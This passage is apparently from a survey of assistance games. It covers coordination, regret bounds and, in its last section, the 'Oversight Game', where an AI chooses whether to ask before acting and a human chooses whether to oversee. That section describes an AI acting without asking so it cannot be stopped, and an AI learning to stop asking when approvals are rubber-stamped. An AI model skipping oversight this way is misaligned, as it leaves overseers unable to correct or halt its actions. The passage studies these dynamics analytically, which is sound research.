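Partners can also agree on something beforehand. Other-Play requires the designers to agree only on a training method, not on a particular policy. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, add a cue that partners can share without an agreement. They encourage agents to direct their visual attention to the same prominent objects, much as people do, and find that this improves coordination with unknown partners more than methods that only avoid arbitrary conventions.

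The simplest agreement between an assistant and its user is for the developer to tell the user the assistant's policy. In the File Deletion game, the developer would only need to say that the assistant runs legacy code and asks about modern code. This description goes out of date if the assistant keeps learning, but Emmons and colleagues prove that a human can still form accurate beliefs if she knows how the game works, the assistant's first policy and its update rule. A well-calibrated guess about the policy is also enough. Few users of a real assistant could do this reasoning, and its developers couldn't easily do it either if the assistant were a large neural network.

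The assistant could instead say what it sees. If it always asks and tells the human which kind of code it has, they get a payoff of 2, the same as if they had pooled their information. But the words also need a shared meaning. If she took "legacy" to mean modern and "modern" to mean legacy, she would allow exactly the wrong code and the pair would get −3/2. If she understands correctly with probability $r$, the expected payoff is $3.5r - 1.5$. This beats the 7/4 available without a message only if $r$ is above 13/14, or about 93%.

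Most words in ordinary language have a meaning that both sides already know, so a simple message like this one should easily pass that threshold. Two agents that invent their own signals during training start with no such meanings. Every equilibrium of the original game also remains an equilibrium when a message channel is added. If the human ignores all messages, the assistant has no reason to send informative ones, and if the messages carry no information, the human has no reason to listen.

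## Learning guarantees for separate learners

The learners in the climbing game got stuck because each adjusted to what the other was already doing. If agent 1 had kept choosing $a_0$ despite the early penalties, agent 2 would have learned that $b_0$ is the best reply, and both would have ended up with 11. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* applies a similar idea to assistance games. The human works out a good joint policy and follows her part of it, while the assistant learns to respond.

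### The repeated game

The human and the assistant play $T$ rounds. In each round:

1. The human sees her current preference $\theta_t$ and takes an action.
2. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds.
3. Both see the reward, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on her preference and the two actions.

The human's preference can change every round, so the assistant has to learn how to respond to each of her actions rather than identify one lasting goal. To do this, it needs to see the reward, which the robot in the 2016 assistance game could not see. The assistant finds out only how good its actual response was, while the human can work out what every other pair of actions would have earned.

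Take a drinks machine with two buttons. The user wants tea, coffee or cocoa, and the machine can make tea, coffee or mocha.

| | Wants tea | Wants coffee | Wants cocoa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine serves tea** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Machine serves coffee** | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| **Machine serves mocha** | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

In the best joint policy, one button gives tea and the other gives mocha, and the user presses the mocha button when they want coffee or cocoa. Over three rounds, one with each preference, the pair earns 1 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.5. With tea and coffee on the buttons, the pair would earn 2.4, and with coffee and mocha only 1.8.

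*Assistance regret* measures how far the pair falls short of a share $\alpha$ of what the best fixed joint policy would have earned on the same preferences:

$$R_T^\alpha = \alpha \max_{\pi^H, \pi^A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi^H, \pi^A; \theta_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward the pair actually received. Over 300 rounds with 100 of each preference, the best joint policy earns 250. A pair that earned 140 has a regret of 110 if $\alpha = 1$, but only 158 − 140 = 18 if $\alpha$ is 63%. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero.

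### Too many joint policies

With $N$ preferences, $M_H$ human actions and $M_A$ assistant actions, there are $M_H^N \cdot M_A^{M_H}$ deterministic joint policies. For ten preferences and five actions per agent, that is $5^{10} \times 5^5 = 5^{15}$, or about 30 billion. The planner can skip most of them, because the human's best response to a known assistant policy is easy to find. It then has to search only the $5^5 = 3{,}125$ assistant policies, but this number still grows exponentially with the number of human actions.

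The paper describes an assistant policy as a set of pairs, such as (button 1, tea), with at most one pair for each human action. Mathematicians call a constraint of this kind a partition matroid. Write $(h, x)$ for a human action $h$ and the assistant's response $x$. If the human has preference $\theta$, the value of a set $S$ is the reward of its best pair for her, and an empty set is worth 0:

$$V_\theta(S) = \max\,\{\, r(h, x; \theta) : (h, x) \in S \,\}.$$

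This function is *submodular*, which means that an extra pair adds the same or less when the set is already larger. The table shows what the machine gains over three rounds by putting mocha on its second button.

| First button | Reward without mocha | Reward with mocha | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in use | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Tea | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Coffee | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

Mocha adds little once coffee is available, because the two drinks please the same people. In every such game, a new pair adds only the amount by which it beats the best pair already in the set. That best pair can only get better as the set grows, so the gain from adding the new pair can only shrink or stay the same. This still holds when the values are summed over different preferences.

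Submodular problems have fast approximate solutions. The paper's algorithm first lets each button serve a mixture of drinks. If a user either likes or dislikes each drink, the algorithm counts her as fully served once the fractions of drinks she likes add up to 1 across all the buttons. This makes the objective concave, so the algorithm can improve the mixtures step by step. It then uses random numbers to turn each mixture into a single drink.

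The pair can lose reward in the rounding. Suppose each of $k$ buttons has a fraction $1/k$ of a drink the user likes. These fractions add up to one whole drink, so she counts as fully served before rounding. But if the algorithm picked a drink for each button independently, she would find nothing she liked with probability $(1 - 1/k)^k$. This is 1/4 for two buttons and approaches $1/e$, about 37%, as $k$ grows. Rounding therefore keeps at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the value.

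No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP. (RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast randomized algorithm never wrongly answers yes and has at least a fixed chance of finding a true yes.) Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish a machine where some menu of $k$ drinks pleases everyone from one where no such menu pleases noticeably more than 63%. A learning algorithm with a better guarantee could tell them apart if we ran it on randomly drawn users and checked whether any of its menus pleased clearly more than 63% of them. More precisely, if RP ≠ NP, then for any $\alpha$ above $1 - 1/e$, an algorithm with polynomial running time per round has regret that either isn't polynomial in the size of the game or grows faster than $T^{1-\epsilon}$ for every positive $\epsilon$.

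This limit applies to large games. When the assistant has only 3,125 policies, a computer could evaluate all of them every round and aim for the full value.

The 63% also depends on where the reward scale starts. In Carey's example from the off-switch section, outcomes run from −50 to 2. If we rescale them to run from 0 to 1, a joint policy that averages 1 on the old scale scores 0.98. Taking 63% of that gives 0.62, which is about −18 on the old scale. The guarantee is therefore weak where disasters are possible.

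### Coordinating while both learn

The second difficulty is that nobody can give the assistant its half of the plan. In the paper's solution, the human runs a planning algorithm on her past preferences. Each round, the algorithm produces a complete joint policy, and she plays her half without waiting to see whether the assistant plays the other half.

The regret then has two parts. The first is how far the planned joint policies fall short of the target. The second is what the pair loses because the assistant isn't yet following its half. While the plan stays the same, the assistant only has to do as well as one fixed policy, which is a standard learning problem. When the plan changes, it may have to learn again. This gives

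$$R_T^\alpha \leq R_T^{\text{plan}} + R_T^{\text{track}}(p) + \delta T.$$

Here $R_T^{\text{track}}(p)$ is how far the assistant falls short of the best sequence of $p$ fixed policies, and $\delta$ is the probability that the plan changes more often than $p$ allows. A good pair of algorithms therefore has a planner that rarely changes its plan and an assistant that adapts quickly.

The planner uses an optimizer that usually keeps its current solution. It also reuses the same random numbers for rounding, so unchanged mixtures always give the same menu. The assistant runs a separate learner for each of the user's actions. Once the user follows the best plan, serving tea when she presses her tea button earns 1 and serving anything else earns 0. When she presses the other button, mocha earns 0.75 on average, coffee 0.7 and tea 0. The assistant can learn these rewards by trial and error without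 knowing what preferences exist.

The planner changes its policy about $\sqrt{T}$ times, ignoring constants and logarithms. Over a stretch of $T/p$ rounds, the assistant loses about $\sqrt{T/p}$, so over all $p$ stretches it loses about $\sqrt{Tp}$. With $p$ around $\sqrt{T}$, this comes to $T^{3/4}$. The full bound, for $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$ and algorithms that run in polynomial time, is

$$O\left(M_H^{5/4} M_A^{3/4}\, T^{3/4} \log(M_A T) + M_A M_H \sqrt{T}\right).$$

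If the human and the assistant share a code in which her actions can encode a new policy for the assistant, regret over $T$ rounds grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. The sequence that announces a message has to be random, so that she is unlikely to produce it by accident. For a million rounds on a machine with ten buttons, the paper's formula gives a sequence of 12 presses, and the probability that she ever produces it by accident is at most one in a million. If the machine makes ten drinks, another ten presses specify a drink for every button, so sending a new policy takes 22 rounds. No pair of algorithms can do better than $\sqrt{T}$ in general, even when the human has only one action and the assistant only has to learn which of two preferences is more common.

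To halve the average shortfall per round, the pair needs about 16 times as many rounds without a code and four times as many with one. But neither bound is informative for short interactions. With five actions each, and taking the unstated constants as 1, the bound without a code stays above $T$, and so guarantees nothing, for more than 200 billion rounds, and the bound with one for about 80 million. The paper notes that the bounds' dependence on the number of actions may be loose, so real performance could be much better.

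### What the guarantee assumes

The human has to follow her algorithm, which sometimes means accepting a worse drink than she could get. Suppose the machine serves coffee on button 1 and mocha on button 2. A user who wants coffee presses 1, and one who wants cocoa presses 2. A user who wants tea likes neither drink, so she presses at random. Over three rounds, serving coffee on button 1 earns 1 and serving mocha on button 2 earns 0.8, while serving tea on either button would earn 0.5. Neither side can do better by changing policy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, worth 1.8.

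A user who follows the best plan starts pressing button 1 only for tea. She presses button 2 when she wants coffee, even though button 1 still serves it. At first the pair earns 0 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5. Once the machine has learned to serve tea on button 1, the pair earns 2.5. A user who always takes the best drink on offer never accepts the lower earnings at first.

The 63% guarantee doesn't rule out the equilibrium worth 1.8, because 63% of 2.5 is only 1.58. But it does rule out much worse equilibria. For example, there could be ten buttons and ten drinks, with each drink the favorite of a tenth of users. If the user presses buttons at random and the machine always serves the same drink, that is also an equilibrium, but the pair gets only 10% of what it could.

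Few people could run the planning algorithm in their heads, and the algorithm needs the reward for every preference and every pair of actions. A program could do the planning for the human, but she would have to report her preferences to it after each round. She could instead report them to the assistant, which could then run the planner and would not have to guess them.

The theorem also requires that the sequence of preferences doesn't depend on what the two players do. Suppose the human has one of three preferences and presses one of two buttons, and the assistant then has to name her preference. An adversary who sees the history of play can work out each player's action probabilities. The pair can succeed on a preference more than half the time only if the assistant names that preference more than half the time after one of the buttons. This can be true of only one preference per button,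 so the pair succeeds at most half the time on at least one of the three, and the adversary can choose such a preference in every round. The best fixed joint policy would have succeeded in at least two thirds of rounds, so regret for $\alpha = 1$ is at least $T/6$.

With five preferences and four buttons, the best fixed policy succeeds at least 80% of the time. Even the weaker guarantee fails, because it would require 63% of that success rate, which is slightly more than half. Real users aren't adversaries, but the theorem doesn't cover even a user who tires of a drink after having it twice.

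The game has no lasting state, and the assistant has no private information. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* leaves open how to extend the analysis to games with either feature, and whether a pair can reach the $\sqrt{T}$ rate without a shared code.

### Agreeing on a strategy in advance

Partners who can agree on more than a code can sometimes learn as well as a single decision-maker. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards and Information Asymmetry* (2026) studies teams whose members may agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate while they learn. In the climbing game, two such agents could agree to try all nine cells in a fixed order and then play the best one. Each would know the other's action from the agreed order, and if both see the same payoff, both choose the cell worth 11 after nine rounds.

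*The Price of Decentralization in Top-K Arm Identification* (2026) explains that a team with one shared reward signal behaves exactly like a centralized learner. This no longer holds if each member sees the reward with separate noise. One agent might then conclude that the cell worth 11 is best while the other concludes that the cell worth 7 is best, and their combined actions would give a reward of −30.

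*Decentralized Multi-Player Q-Learning in Episodic Markov Decision Processes with Information Asymmetry* (2026) extends this work to multi-step problems. Its bounds on the team's performance are relative to the best joint policy rather than to a 63% share of it.

| What the learners can see | Growth of regret | Share of the best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance game: the assistant sees her action and the reward | $T^{3/4}$ | 63% |
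| The same, with a shared code | $\sqrt{T}$ | 63% |
| Team: a common reward, but not each other's actions | $\sqrt{T}$ | 100% |
| Team: each other's actions, but separately noisy rewards | $\sqrt{T}$ | 100% |
| Team: neither | $T^{2/3}$ | 100% |

The team bounds grow with the number of joint actions, which is exponential in the number of members. Members of these teams also share a common reward and have no private preferences, so they can reproduce each other's reasoning. An assistant can't reproduce the human's reasoning, because her plan depends on preferences it never observes.

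### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) drops the hidden preference and studies when an AI should defer. An existing agent, which nobody can retrain, proposes an action at each step. The AI chooses whether to act on the proposal or ask, and at the same time the human chooses whether to trust or oversee.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI acts** | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
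| **AI asks** | The proposed action goes ahead | The human can replace it or shut the AI down |

The human can't stop an AI that doesn't ask, so safety depends on the AI's willingness to do so. Their payoffs may differ, and the main guarantee needs two conditions. First, the game must be a *Markov potential game*. This means that a single function $\Phi$ captures both players' incentives: when either changes policy alone, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$. The payoffs then have the form

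$$V^A = \Phi(\pi^H, \pi^A) + U^A(\pi^H), \qquad V^H = \Phi(\pi^H, \pi^A) + U^H(\pi^A).$$

Second, $U^H$ must not fall when the AI switches from asking to acting. If such a switch in one situation doesn't lower the AI's payoff, it can't lower $\Phi$, because $U^A$ doesn't depend on the AI's policy. Since $U^H$ doesn't fall either, the switch can't make the human worse off.

A common payoff satisfies both conditions, but the guarantee is then obvious. A single decision shows how much further the guarantee extends. The proposed action is worth $x$ to the AI and $y$ to the human, and overseeing shuts the AI down for a payoff of 0. The changes in $\Phi$ must add up to zero around the four cells of the table, moving one switch at a time. If the human starts overseeing while the AI is asking, $\Phi$ changes by $-y$. If the AI then switches to acting, $\Phi$ changes by $x$. The other two switches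 change nothing, so $x$ must equal $y$.

The AI and the user can still differ in how much asking or overseeing bothers them, but they have to agree on the value of the action. An AI with a sign error in its reward function, like Carey's, fails the first condition. A user who minds when code runs without her approval can fail the second, because she loses something whenever the AI stops asking.

Overman and Bayati also prove an approximate version. If the players share a reward except for private terms of at most $\kappa$ per step, a switch that doesn't hurt the AI lowers the human's payoff by at most $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is $400\kappa$, so even small reward differences can matter over a long game.

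Their main experiments use a common reward with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. If any joint policy is completely safe, then one of the safe policies requires the least oversight, and neither player can improve on it alone without giving up safety. Separate learners don't necessarily find it. In a gridworld test, an unsafe action lowers the reward by 50, and asking and overseeing lower it by 0.1 each. For a single dangerous step, the payoffs are:

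| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI acts** | −50 | −50.1 |
| **AI asks** | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Like the file-format game, this game has two matching equilibria, and in the worse one nobody asks or oversees. But asking is better than not asking whenever the human oversees more than 0.2% of the time, so learners that start by choosing at random should easily avoid that equilibrium.

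In the test, the existing agent had learned its route before the designers added lava at three places along it. When the AI asked and the human oversaw, the system took a random safe action. The rate of unsafe actions fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 training iterations, and the players' intervention rates fell from about 50% to 28%.

The larger experiment used 144 office and household tasks, 30 of them held out for testing. In one task, a user asks an assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock without making clear who is invited or when access should end. Two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters played the AI and the human, and each learned separately from the common reward. On average across ten runs that Overman and Bayati call successful, the copies learned to intervene almost exclusively at risky steps.

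| | Risky steps, at first | Risky steps, after training | Safe steps, at first | Safe steps, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI asks** | about 85% | 99.4% | 40–50% | 3.9% |
| **"Human" oversees** | about 85% | 99.8% | 40–50% | 2.7% |

The models started close to the good equilibrium, partly because their prompts told them to ask about, or check, anything risky or ambiguous. They mostly learned not to ask about or check safe steps. Asking and overseeing each lowered the reward by 3. When the assistant sets how long the guests' access lasts, acting without oversight has a 75% chance of a penalty of 40, an average loss of 30, so asking is worthwhile only if the human oversees at least about 10% of the time. If a busy person approved nearly every request unread, the AI would learn to stop asking.
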